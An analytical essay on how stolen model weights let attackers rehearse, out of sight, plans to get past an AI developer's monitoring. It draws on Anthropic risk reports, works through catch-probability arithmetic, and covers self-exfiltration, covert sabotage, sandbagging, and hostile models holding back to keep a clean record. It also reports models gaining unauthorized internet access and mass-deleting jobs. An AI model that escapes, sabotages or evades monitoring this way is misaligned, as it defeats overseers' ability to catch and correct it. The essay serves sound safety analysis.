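# Practising attacks on AI monitoring with stolen model weights

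## Monitored models, stolen weights and practice out of sight

Companies that build advanced AI models increasingly use them as agents that write code, run commands and operate other software over many steps, often without a person approving each one. Nobody can yet prove how such a model will behave in every situation, so developers use software, other AI models and human reviewers to check its actions and flag suspicious ones. Part of the case for using the model is that someone would probably notice if it tried something harmful. Theft of the model weakens that case, because whoever holds a private copy can test harmful plans on it, discard the ones that fail without the developer seeing them, and try only the ones that work on the real system.

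### What a thief takes

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's software runs the model on huge amounts of text, and later on tasks with scored results, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its own model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the size of that model's weights as multiple terabytes.

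A copy behaves like the original because the probability of each output depends only on the weights and the input. The program turns the input text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It draws one fragment, appends it, and repeats. The probability of an output y can therefore be written as p(y | x, w), where x is the input and w the weights, and it does not depend on who owns the computer. Rounding differs slightly between chips, and random draws mean that two runs may not match word for word, but this is also true of two runs on the developer's own machines. Over many runs, the copy will comply with a given request about as often as the original does.

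This holds only for the same x. For an agent, x includes the developer's standing instructions, the files the agent has opened, the results of earlier commands and any notes it has kept. A thief who gives the copy a different x gets different behaviour, and can't reliably work out from the weights what x looks like inside the company.

The holder can also change w. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers could retrain a stolen model to remove its safety training. This will appeal to someone who wants the model's help with a crime. But an attacker who wants to practise also has a reason to keep an unaltered copy, because a retrained model is no longer an accurate substitute for the one still running in the developer's systems.

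Some protections are not in a model's weights. Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, with added safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a thief takes a model's weights, safeguards that run as separate software stay behind, as do the developer's logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors misused a key to reach Anthropic's models and that nobody took weights. Anthropic cut off that access on the day it learned of it, according to the article, but a developer cannot cut off access to a copy on someone else's hardware.

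### What monitoring consists of

The monitored model is the copy that works under observation inside the developer's systems. "The monitor" means everything that observes it, including people. Anthropic's April 2026 description of its own arrangement shows what the parts are, though other developers may do things differently.

Most of the checking happened after the event. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, read records of what Mythos Preview had done in internal use. In one setup it read only what the model had written, including its written-out reasoning; in another it also read the input that the model was responding to. Flagged records went to a second stage, which discarded common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. Researchers then read about 50 records a week themselves and escalated the worrying ones. (Anthropic calls this "offline monitoring". The word "offline" there means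 "later". In "offline rehearsal", below, it means "on somebody else's machines".)

Flagging a model's action does little good unless people respond. At Anthropic, staff report the episode internally and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They can undo what the model did, look for similar actions elsewhere, fix the weakness that allowed it, or change the training of later models. The company had not evaluated how well such investigations work, and it expected them to catch blatant misbehaviour more reliably than subtle misbehaviour. Anthropic also has less formal checks. Staff review the model's code and research output because they know it makes mistakes, and ordinary security systems look for intrusions.

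Reading records afterwards helps only when the damage can be undone. To prevent irreversible damage, the developer needs checks that act before the harm occurs. Anthropic already required human review of code before it entered shared codebases, and it confined some agents to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It added a faster check in the summer of 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, that now monitors test environments in real time. When it detects the model trying to break out or finding unauthorized internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company built a similar classifier for higher-risk training environments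 and began reviewing records from most other internal use of its frontier agents after the event.

### The argument that rests on the monitor

An oversight-based safety argument does not require the model to have good intentions. It can go like this:

To do serious damage, a model would have to act where the monitor can see it, probably more than once. The monitor would catch at least one attempt, and the developer would then step in before the harm became severe.

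According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a chain of this kind for reversible harms from internal use: a model that acts harmfully will likely do so several times, monitoring will cover many of those attempts, staff will probably detect at least one, and they will probably fix the problem once they detect it.

The argument can hold even if the monitor is imperfect, as monitors are in practice. In April, Anthropic wrote that it knew of weaknesses in its monitoring. It judged Mythos Preview unlikely to build attacks on them, because the model did not know about them and because of "the absence of feedback to iterate against". A monitored model that tried to learn by trial and error how to get past the checks would have to make its errors while being monitored, and any one error could expose it. Anthropic also conceded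 that its after-the-event monitoring relied to a significant extent on security by obscurity, meaning protection that depends on the attacker not knowing how the defence works.

Stealing a copy of the model doesn't change the monitor, so the same plan tried in the same place is as likely to be flagged as it was before the theft. But the thief gains a second place to try things, with feedback and without a developer watching. Lack of feedback then protects the monitor's weak spots less, and their protection depends more on obscurity.

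Anthropic came close to making this point when it discussed how harmful plans might spread through channels outside the company. It acknowledged that unmonitored planning could produce strategies for getting around its monitoring and security, but set the worry aside because such planning seemed beyond the care and strategic competence that Mythos Preview usually displayed. That judgement about one model at one time is weak evidence of what a more capable model could do, or what an intelligence service could do with a copy of the weights and a year to spend.

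### Offline rehearsal

Security specialists have long known that attackers like to practise on a copy of their target. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped by purpose. Under exfiltration, the removal of data from a victim's network, MITRE writes that thieves may take data because it is valuable intellectual property or because they want it for staging future operations. Under attack staging, the preparation of an attack on a model, MITRE notes that some of the work happens offline and is "thus difficult to mitigate".

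Two MITRE entries closely fit stolen weights. *Full AI Model Access* covers an attacker who knows a model's architecture and parameters completely, and who may take the model away to craft and check attacks offline, where the victim can hardly detect the activity. *Verify Attack* covers the checking, which an attacker can do through the developer's own query service or on an offline copy. The attacker gains confidence that the attack works and can launch it whenever he chooses. An attack verified once may then be used against many devices that run the same model. MITRE adds that testing is hard to detect either way, because an attacker can keep the number of queries small. But even a few queries to the developer's service leave records with the developer, while no amount of testing on a private copy does.

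These entries treat the model as the target of the attack. The mention of a "class ontology", the set of categories into which a model sorts its inputs, suggests something like an image classifier that an attacker wants to fool. Neither entry discusses a monitor that watches an AI agent, so extending them to that case is an inference, though a short one. An attacker who must get past a monitor needs to know whether the model will carry out a plan and whether the monitor will miss it. Practice therefore requires a replica, an imitation of both the model and the monitor. Offline rehearsal is the testing of plans against a replica that the developer cannot see, while a live attempt is made in the developer's real system, where the monitor could catch it.

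Suppose an attacker has twenty plans and doesn't know which would work. Without a replica of the model and its monitor, he has to test them live, and the monitor may flag an early attempt. With a replica, he can test all twenty in private, discard the nineteen that the replica model refuses or the replica monitor flags, and make one live attempt. The developer sees a long quiet period and then that single attempt.

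How much the thief can trust that one plan depends on how accurately he can replicate both the monitored model and its monitor, and his replica of the monitor is likely to be worse. Given the right input, the stolen weights reproduce the monitored model almost perfectly, but they contain no copy of the monitor. In Anthropic's April arrangement, the main automated monitors for Mythos Preview ran on a different model, Opus 4.6. A thief with the Mythos Preview weights would still have had to guess at Opus 4.6's behaviour, its instructions, and the habits of the researchers who read the flagged records.

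### Who might hold a copy

People listing the reasons for stealing model weights can easily leave out rehearsal, which is practice against the developer's monitoring. Banerjee lists misuse, resale to other states, early access to a model that would speed up the thief's own AI research, public release on ideological grounds, and escape by the model itself, but not rehearsal. His is one quick list, which he says he spent an hour polishing, so it proves nothing about the field. Most of the harms on it come from what the stolen copy does in the world, so anyone reasoning from such a list could miss that rehearsal makes the developer's own copy more dangerous. A developer who thinks of theft only as a loss of property could then keep using the old safety argument for that copy unchanged.

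Whether a possible holder of the stolen weights has any use for rehearsal depends largely on whether they need the monitored model's cooperation. Cooperation here means only that the model carries out the harmful step, either because it shares the aim or because someone has misled it. Banerjee does not address which holders would benefit from rehearsal, and the answers below are inferences from the holders' likely motives.

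A state intelligence service probably wants the model's abilities first. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing a model that its developer still keeps for internal use, because a country that lags in AI could use it for its own AI research. That would not require the monitored model's cooperation. The service might need that cooperation to spy on a rival's unfinished research or quietly sabotage it, if it chose to work through the agents that the developer already trusts. A state also has the hardware, the patience and perhaps the other stolen documents to build a good replica, and Anthropic did not design its protections for weights to stop the most capable state attackers.

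Criminal groups want money, and most ways of making it require only a copy of the model. They can strip out its safety training and use it for fraud or break-ins. Selling it is less promising. Banerjee thinks a state might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the value of stolen weights when freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months. Practising attacks on monitoring would be useful to a gang if its chosen victim used an agent with the same weights to handle something worth stealing. The gang would then need to make that agent act against its owner and get past any monitoring the victim has, which may not resemble the developer's.

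An insider may have any of these motives, or may be working for one of the other holders. Insiders often need the model least, since they can misuse their own permissions directly. Unlike the other holders, an employee may know what the monitor checks, how often, and who reads the results. Security by obscurity depends on attackers not knowing these things. An insider's help could turn an outsider's mediocre replica into a good one.

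The last kind of holder is the model itself. In self-exfiltration, a model obtains its own weights and runs them on computers outside the developer's control. Banerjee supposes that a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's) might do this to operate freely. Its aims after that are more speculative than those of human holders, and many would not involve the developer. But some things exist only inside the developer's systems, such as the training data of future models, and Anthropic counts tampering with that data among the pathways to serious harm. A model outside those systems would need help from the copies still inside to reach such things.

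The escaped model might get that help without deceiving anyone, since those copies run on the same weights. If the aim that drove the escape is in the weights, the monitored model has it too. If the aim came from something unusual in the input of one session (from x and not from w, in the notation above), the other copies may not share it and could refuse or report the request. A human thief may begin rehearsing even if the monitored model has never misbehaved. A model that copies itself out has to escape before it can rehearse, and the monitor has a chance to catch that live attempt.

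## Why repeated attempts are expected to be caught

A monitor that misses most harmful attempts can still protect well against an attacker who has to make many of them. If it catches each live attempt independently with probability p, it misses all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.3 and n = 10, this is about 0.028, so the monitor catches at least one of the ten attempts about 97% of the time.

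A weaker monitor needs more attempts to catch an attacker. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with probability p = 0.1, the chance of at least one catch is 65% after ten attempts and 96% after thirty. At p = 0.01, the chance is only 10% after ten attempts, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. When p is small, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p attempts, because the probability of no catches in n attempts, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

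Here p covers every step from the harmful act to a person understanding it, so it can be much lower than the monitor's score on a test. Suppose an automated monitor reads the relevant passage 60% of the time and flags it 80% of the time when it does. The filter for false alarms then keeps 80% of the real cases, and the researcher who reads the summary recognises 80% of those. Multiplying these rates gives a p of about 0.31, even though each stage passes on most of the cases that reach it.

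### Deterrence and evidence

The arithmetic supports one claim about what a hostile model will do and another about what its developer can conclude if nothing happens.

Deterrence depends on how the model itself weighs the odds. Suppose a plan needs n attempts to go unnoticed, and each has an independent probability p of being caught. The model gains G if the plan works and loses L if the developer finds out (through retraining, say, or reduced access). Trying is worthwhile only if (1 − p)^n × G is larger than (1 − (1 − p)^n) × L. With p = 0.3, a plan that needs one attempt is worthwhile if G exceeds about 0.43 L, while a plan that needs ten is worthwhile only if G exceeds about 34 L. Deterrence works on a model that knows about the monitor, weighs the odds and cares about the consequences. It does little to stop a model that causes harm through recklessness, and most of the worrying behaviour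 that Anthropic observed in Mythos Preview was reckless, with the model working around obstacles to finish a task, usually in the open.

The evidence form of the argument infers from the absence of caught attempts that the model is probably harmless. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is hostile, and that a hostile model would have made ten attempts by now. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being caught (p = 0.3), a hostile model would have a clean record only 2.8% of the time, while, ignoring false alarms, a harmless one always would. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the model is hostile falls to 0.1 × 0.028 / (0.1 × 0.028 + 0.9), or about 0.3%.

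Anthropic relies mainly on the evidence form. In April it argued that its earlier models could not have reliably hidden hostile aims across so much use, that warning signs would have appeared, and that none had. It inferred that its training methods tend not to produce dangerous goals that models pursue consistently. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used the same kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought several of the report's subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

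But deterrence weakens this evidence, because a hostile model that holds back has the same clean record as a harmless one. If half of hostile models would hold back in the example above, the clean record lowers the suspicion from 10% to about 5%, instead of 0.3%. A developer who cites both the clean record as proof of good intentions and the monitor as a deterrent is therefore partly double-counting.

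In an April report, Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle decide that it cannot risk getting caught, and then either do nothing or act only in ways that would stay unnoticed for many months after public release. A lack of bad behaviour would then not be sufficient evidence of good intentions. Anthropic argued that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to have reached such a strategy without earlier failures that would have revealed it. It was also reassured by a limited amount of work on recent models' internal computations. The argument applies less well to Mythos Preview, the subject of the report, than to earlier models. The jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases, and Anthropic said it gave the track record of earlier models less weight for that reason.

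In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, the blogger thezvi expects this to get worse as models improve. A model that sees the downsides of a harmful strategy may not start using it until well after it becomes able to. He compares this to how people who would be ruined by discovery often don't act until they are cornered or will soon be unable to wait. If he is right, a long clean record is the weakest evidence about the models that are best at judging their chances.

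A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody checked it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three break-ins during security tests, which happened after a misconfigured third-party test environment let its models reach the internet. As thezvi points out, Anthropic did not notice the incidents at the time and found them in a large retrospective review that it began after events at OpenAI. In April the company had said that its automated monitoring of internal use did not cover most evaluations, although it kept logs of most of them. For activity that no monitor reads, p is zero until somebody checks the logs, so any number of attempts could go unnoticed.

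Testing before release can still miss misbehaviour. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's monitoring detected this behaviour, but its pre-release audit missed it because the audit had not created the conditions that triggered it. The number of opportunities the model had to misbehave during the audit, n, was in effect zero.

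### The argument in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has been publishing its version of the argument in a series of risk reports. The first was a pilot describing the state of risk in early summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic let METR and an internal stress-testing team read the passages it had removed from the public version. The February *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) was the first under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the most severe risks. Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. Unlike the documents released with each new model, which mostly cover what the model can do, a risk report also covers the protections around the company's models and gives an overall judgement. In February Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be "very low but not negligible".

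The two parts of the April report on Mythos Preview cover the two conditions for harm: the model must attempt something harmful, and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic estimated the likelihood of the first from its tests of the model's behaviour and of the second from its monitoring and security. It concluded that the overall risk was very low, but higher than for previous models.

Anthropic thought that its after-the-event monitoring would catch most kinds of harmful act with high probability, and that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once. It made an exception for what it called acute attacks, in which the first attack changes the model's weights or instructions to discourage further attacks.

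A footnote gives the mathematics. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability a, independently of the rest. (The footnote calls this probability p, which here already means the chance of a catch.) The probability of exactly one attack is n × a × (1 − a)^(n−1). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero shows that this is largest at a = 1/n, when the model attacks once on average. The probability is then (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 44% for three opportunities, 39% for ten, and falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. So even a model with the best rate for a single attack has a 56% chance of attacking either never or at least twice when n = 3, and this chance rises towards 63% as n grows. A model with a less well-tuned rate will do so more often.

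The footnote mistakenly gives (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) as the probability of "never or at least twice". That expression is the probability of exactly one attack, so the correct formula is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). The percentages Anthropic states are correct.

A more serious problem is that the footnote groups "never" with "at least twice", while Anthropic's claim was that a model which attacked at least once would likely attack several times. At the tuned rate and for large n, the model never attacks with probability 37%, attacks once with probability 37%, and attacks twice or more with probability 26%. So if it attacks at all, it attacks only once about 58% of the time, and the claim is false at this rate. The claim becomes true only when the average number of attacks rises above about 1.26. A model that averages 0.1 attacks will, if it ever attacks, attack only once about 95% of the time.

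The footnote still limits the danger, because it caps the overall chance of a lone attack, and a model that never attacks does no harm. But when there are so few attempts, protection depends mostly on p, the chance that the monitor catches each one. If a model averages one attack over many opportunities, the chance that it attacks at least once and the monitor misses every attack is e^(−p) − e^(−1). That is about 4% if the monitor catches 90% of attempts, and more than a third if it catches 30%. The 97% at the start of this section was for ten attempts. Anthropic's argument needs a high catch rate as well as the expectation of repeated attacks, and Anthropic asserts both.

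Anthropic also doubted that Mythos Preview could control how often it attacked. It asked several models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 managed this when they had an obvious source of randomness and a method for using it, but Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings without such a source, every model's rate fell to zero. This result is reassuring about rare attacks, but it is better evidence that a model would never attack than that it would attack at least twice.

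In another test, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a hidden task only when it was confident of going unnoticed. On one benchmark, the most effective version of this instruction led the model to attempt only one task, on which it went unnoticed about 35% of the time, a marked improvement. On a second benchmark, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably pick good moments to act, but warned that neither benchmark closely matches the real situations that cause concern.

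How much the number of attempts matters depends on the harm. For each of six routes to serious harm, Anthropic described the acts required and rated how much its monitoring helps:

| Route to harm | What the model would have to do | Help from monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, across the board | Very many small acts that look like honest mistakes | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | A smaller set of well-chosen acts | Moderate |
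| Planting hidden weaknesses in code | Many attempts, a lot of strategic thought, or both | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Produce more data than fits in one session | Weak |
| Copying weights out and operating elsewhere | A number of highly suspicious acts at the start | Weak |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Possibly one successful launch | Weak |

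Monitoring gets a "moderate" rating for targeted sabotage and for planted weaknesses in code. For both, Anthropic thought that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because one discovery would lead staff to search for others like it. Deliberately poor research involves far more acts, but each resembles an ordinary mistake, so the chance of catching any one of them is small. That chance may not even be comparable with the others, because a reviewer can notice a bug without noticing that it was intentional. An unmonitored copy inside the company is dangerous because there may be only one launch to catch, although that launch might be easy to recognise as wrong.

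### What changed in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The Next Web reported that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, Anthropic thought its individual claims would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi would rate the risk "medium", but notes that none of these words has a strict definition. Without strict definitions, the change is hard to interpret as a measurement.

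The August report keeps the earlier reasoning about repeated attempts but places it in a new formal structure. It breaks risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

It also shows how much depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledged that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. If a model has strong covert abilities, p is small, so repeated attempts no longer reliably lead to a catch and a clean record is only weak evidence about intent. Anthropic claimed only that it was "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unrecognised misalignment that shows up across many situations. thezvi rejects even that, arguing that a developer who has failed to notice such a problem has probably not prevented its effects.

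The report also covered a more capable internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

### What has to be true

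The argument needs three premises that the formula (1 − p)^n does not show:

- Attempts are independent of each other.
- A catch leads to an effective response.
- The attacker can find out what works only by trying it live.

Independence matters because a monitor's average catch rate doesn't show whether it always misses some kinds of plan. A monitor that catches 30% of attempts overall might have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, whatever the plan. In that case, ten attempts all go undetected 3% of the time. But the monitor might instead catch three in ten kinds of plan every time and never catch the other seven. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it ten times would then go undetected 70% of the time, and the later attempts wouldn't raise the developer's chance of catching it.

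Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in their monitoring, to find out whether Mythos Preview knew about the gaps. None of the models named them. The company therefore treated the gaps as something like a fixed reduction in the catch rate, which assumes that the model runs into them by chance. thezvi also asks whether misses are random when he discusses the August set-up's filter for discarding false alarms, which in two of Anthropic's tests also removed most of the real cases. He is not very worried if the losses are random, but he thinks the developer has a real problem if they follow a pattern or if a model can trick the filter.

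A flagged event may still get no response. Mythos Preview twice mass-deleted computing jobs by accident, and both times the first stage of monitoring flagged the event but the later stages did not bring it to anyone's attention. Anthropic thought this was probably because the filter concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Even a person who sees the record could misread it. thezvi doubts that a sign of serious hostility would stand out from the misbehaviour that the company already detects and tolerates. Staff who have seen a hundred reckless shortcuts could mistake the first deliberate attack for another one. That attack would count as caught in the sense that p measures, but the attacker could carry on.

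Anthropic's case depends more on the premise about learning than its place in the report suggests. The company wrote that Mythos Preview might be capable of every task involved in the six routes to harm if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and "the ability to fail and iterate". So Anthropic generally set aside arguments about what the model couldn't do, and asked whether it could do these tasks covertly and without practice. Failures on a private copy of the weights do not add to n as failures inside the company's systems do.

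## How practice on a copy takes the risk out of the search

An attacker who acts through a monitored model has to find a plan that works and then carry it out. He has to do both in the developer's systems, where the developer can see him, unless he has a copy of the model. A copy lets him search for the plan elsewhere and use the developer's systems only to carry it out.

This matters because much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing what works and having to keep trying, which makes n, the number of live attempts, large. When Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview might copy its own weights out of the company, it was somewhat reassured that the model "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". The company expected to detect a failed attempt and then have time to add protections.

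Attackers can sometimes separate the search for an attack from its execution without stealing anything. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* lists training a proxy model to stand in for the target as one way to prepare an attack. A thief who has the target's weights doesn't need to train a proxy.

### The calculation with a perfect replica

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real monitor, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attacker can think of many plans, and a share q of them would work, meaning that the monitored model would carry them out and nobody would notice in time. The monitor catches all the others, and the developer shuts the attacker out after the first catch.

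An attacker without a copy picks a plan and tries it. He succeeds with probability q, and if he fails he gets no second try.

With a perfect replica of the model and its monitoring, the attacker can test N plans in private. If each plan works independently with probability q, all N fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so he finds at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Because the replica is perfect, that plan also works in the real system. With q = 1% and N = 500, (0.99)^500 is about 0.007, so his chance of success is about 99.3%, compared with 1% without the replica.

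Practising on a copy cuts the attacker's chance of getting caught from 99% to zero. In the 0.7% of cases where he finds no plan that works, he can choose not to attack, and the developer never learns that he was looking for one. The threat of being caught therefore no longer deters him. An attacker with a 1% chance of success should try only if the gain is more than 99 times the loss from being caught, but one who already knows that his plan works should try for any gain.

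The table gives the chance of success for other values of q and N.

| Share of plans that work (q) | No copy | 50 private tests | 500 private tests | 5,000 private tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer improves its monitoring so that q falls from 1% to 0.1%. An attacker without a copy becomes ten times less likely to succeed. A thief can cancel the improvement by testing ten times as many plans, because when q is small his chance of success depends almost entirely on q × N. The extra tests take computing time and ideas but add no risk.

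Practice helps even more with plans that combine several steps. Suppose a plan has three steps, and 1% of the ways of doing each step would work. An attacker who picks blindly has a one-in-a-million chance of getting all three right. A thief who can test the steps separately, with 500 private tests for each, has about a 98% chance of finding a workable version of all three. His real chance of success could be lower, since steps that work separately may not work together. But a developer still can't dismiss a plan just because it needs several unlikely things to go right.

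### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that the first catch stops the attacker is too strict, since staff may misread what they have caught. If they act only after the fifth catch, an attacker without a copy gets five tries and succeeds about 4.9% of the time when q is 1%. That is higher than 1% but still far below 99.3%.

Some live failures also go unnoticed, for example because the model refuses and nobody reads the refusal. Suppose each live attempt succeeds with probability q, gets the attacker caught with probability c, and otherwise fails without consequences. An attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or gets caught then succeeds with probability q / (q + c). With q = 1% and c = 20%, this is about 4.8%. With c = 1%, it is 50%, and he hardly needs a copy. Theft therefore does the most damage to a developer whose monitoring was good at noticing failures, because one who rarely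 noticed them already had a weak safety argument.

The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent, but five hundred real plans might not be. The number of different ideas the thief can test matters more than the number of tests he runs. If the plans are variations on five ideas, and each idea works in all its variations or in none, he has in effect made only five tests, and his chance of finding a workable plan is about 5%.

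A less obvious assumption is that a plan either always works or never does. Suppose instead that the monitor misses things purely by chance, so that every plan has a 1% chance of getting through each time anyone tries it. A thief who runs 500 tests will see about five successes. But when he repeats one of those plans in the real system, it still has only a 1% chance of getting through, so practising hasn't improved his odds.

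Whether a real monitor misses an attack probably depends partly on the plan and partly on luck, so each plan has its own chance of getting through. An attacker without a copy of the monitor gets roughly the average of those chances, while a thief who tests each plan many times on a copy can pick the best. For example, suppose that 99% of plans get through 1% of the time and the remaining 1% get through 60% of the time. The average is 1.6%, but a thief who has tested 500 plans will almost certainly have found one that gets through 60% of the time. The copy helps him more when the gap between the average plan and the best plan is larger. This gives developers a reason to add random checks, which lower the best plan's chances and happen at times the thief can't predict.

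The developer is best off if no workable plan exists, because q is then zero and the thief can practise for ever without finding one. But a developer usually can't know that q is zero. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be zero or 1%. An attacker without a copy then succeeds about 0.5% of the time, and one with 500 private tests succeeds about 50% of the time. After the theft, the developer can therefore no longer rely on gaps in its monitoring being rare and has to ask whether any exist.

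Testing can't easily settle that question. If the developer's own testers try 1,000 plans chosen independently and none works, they can be 95% confident that q is below about 0.3%. But at q = 0.3%, a thief with 500 private tests still succeeds about 78% of the time. For the monitoring Anthropic had in April, q was above zero anyway, because the company knew of weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that some strategies could make one monitor's catch rate very low if the model knew about them.

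Assuming a perfect replica favours the thief most. An imperfect one would produce false passes, plans that work on the replica but fail in the real system, and each one brings back some of the risk of getting caught.

### What a clean record is worth

Rehearsal also weakens the argument that a clean record is evidence that the model is harmless. To apply Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies the odds that the model is hostile by the chance that a hostile model would have a clean record, divided by the chance that a harmless one would. If there are no false alarms, a harmless model always has a clean record, so the divisor is 1.

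Suppose the developer initially sees a 10% chance that the model is hostile (odds of 1 to 9) and thinks a hostile model would leave traces 95% of the time. Only 5% of hostile models would then have a clean record, so a clean record cuts the odds by a factor of 20, to 1 to 180, or a probability of about 0.6%. Now suppose that a hostile model acts only on plans that someone has already rehearsed, and that this lowers the chance of traces to 20%. Then 80% of hostile models would have a clean record, so a clean record cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.25, to 1 to 11.25, or a probability of about 8%.

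The developer has the same logs whether or not the weights were stolen, but a theft changes how likely those logs would be if the model were hostile. So a theft can weaken a safety argument without anything unusual appearing in the logs.

A developer will rarely know whether anyone has rehearsed. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile model would have had this kind of help, the chance of a clean record from a hostile model is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. A clean record therefore cuts the odds of hostility eightfold, to a probability of about 1.4%. Better monitoring of unrehearsed attempts can't improve this much, because even if every one of them left traces, the 10% chance of rehearsal would limit the cut to 12.5-fold.

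Records from before the theft keep more of their value. If nobody had a copy then, nobody could have rehearsed an attack on it, so a year of use without incident is still evidence about the model's own aims. It is weaker evidence about whether a thief could mislead the model into doing harm, because perhaps nobody had tried.

The 95% figure is open to doubt even without a theft. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "reliability claims" for claims that an assessment would have revealed a misaligned model if there had been one. It argues that neither tests of what models can do nor auditing games strongly support such claims. In an auditing game, investigators look for a problem that colleagues have deliberately given to a model. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 was also about how likely the alignment assessment was to find a problem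 that existed.

The available results are hard to turn into a single figure for the chance that a hostile model leaves traces. In one of Anthropic's exercises, an automated audit with no human help identified models instructed to behave oddly in seven cases out of ten. If the true chance were 70%, a clean record would reduce a 10% suspicion to about 3.2%. If rehearsal lowered that chance to 20%, the same record would reduce the suspicion only to about 8%. The models in the exercise were older and weren't hostile, so we can't take the true chance from it. But the example shows that the weaker a developer's evidence is, the less a theft can undermine it.

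Training may also select for models that are good at hiding. Redwood Research points out that consistent harmful aims might survive training only in a model with strong covert abilities. Anthropic adds that training penalises openly harmful behaviour, so any harmful tendencies that showed up in training and survived are more likely to be careful or covert. If so, the hostile models that remain are less likely to leave traces than the average misbehaving model. Rehearsal selects in a similar way, since the thief keeps the plans that leave no traces.

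Good behaviour in tests is also limited as evidence because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its scenarios. It called this encouraging but insufficient to conclude that models will never do so in real use. When prompted, all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use, and it tested only a limited number of scenarios.

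Records from real use avoid that problem only if someone reads them. Models in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, according to thezvi, and nobody noticed at the time. A 95% figure would be too high for any activity the monitor doesn't cover.

Developers already take precautions against a similar loss of evidence in training. Anthropic says it does not directly train its models against its monitors or alignment audits, which it keeps as held-out tests. If it kept adjusting a model until the monitor stopped flagging it, the lack of flags might show only that the model had learned to satisfy the monitor. A thief can cause the same problem from outside the company by repeatedly discarding the plans that a replica monitor flags. Anthropic's precautions aren't perfect. A Claude model that reviewed the August risk report noted that some evaluations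 had leaked into training data, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

In one stress test, Anthropic found that its monitoring of training held up against a single attempt at disguise but not against repeated attempts with feedback. The company considered repeated attempts unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against that monitoring. That reasoning is fair for a model in training, which never gets the feedback, but it doesn't apply to a thief who can build a good replica and make as many attempts as he likes.

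### The loss of feedback

Failed attacks in the real system help the developer by showing that someone or something is attempting them and which weaknesses to fix. Anthropic argues that catching Mythos Preview copying out its weights might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. That judgement depends on the company's view that an escaped Mythos Preview could do only limited damage, but catching an attempt would help even if that view were wrong.

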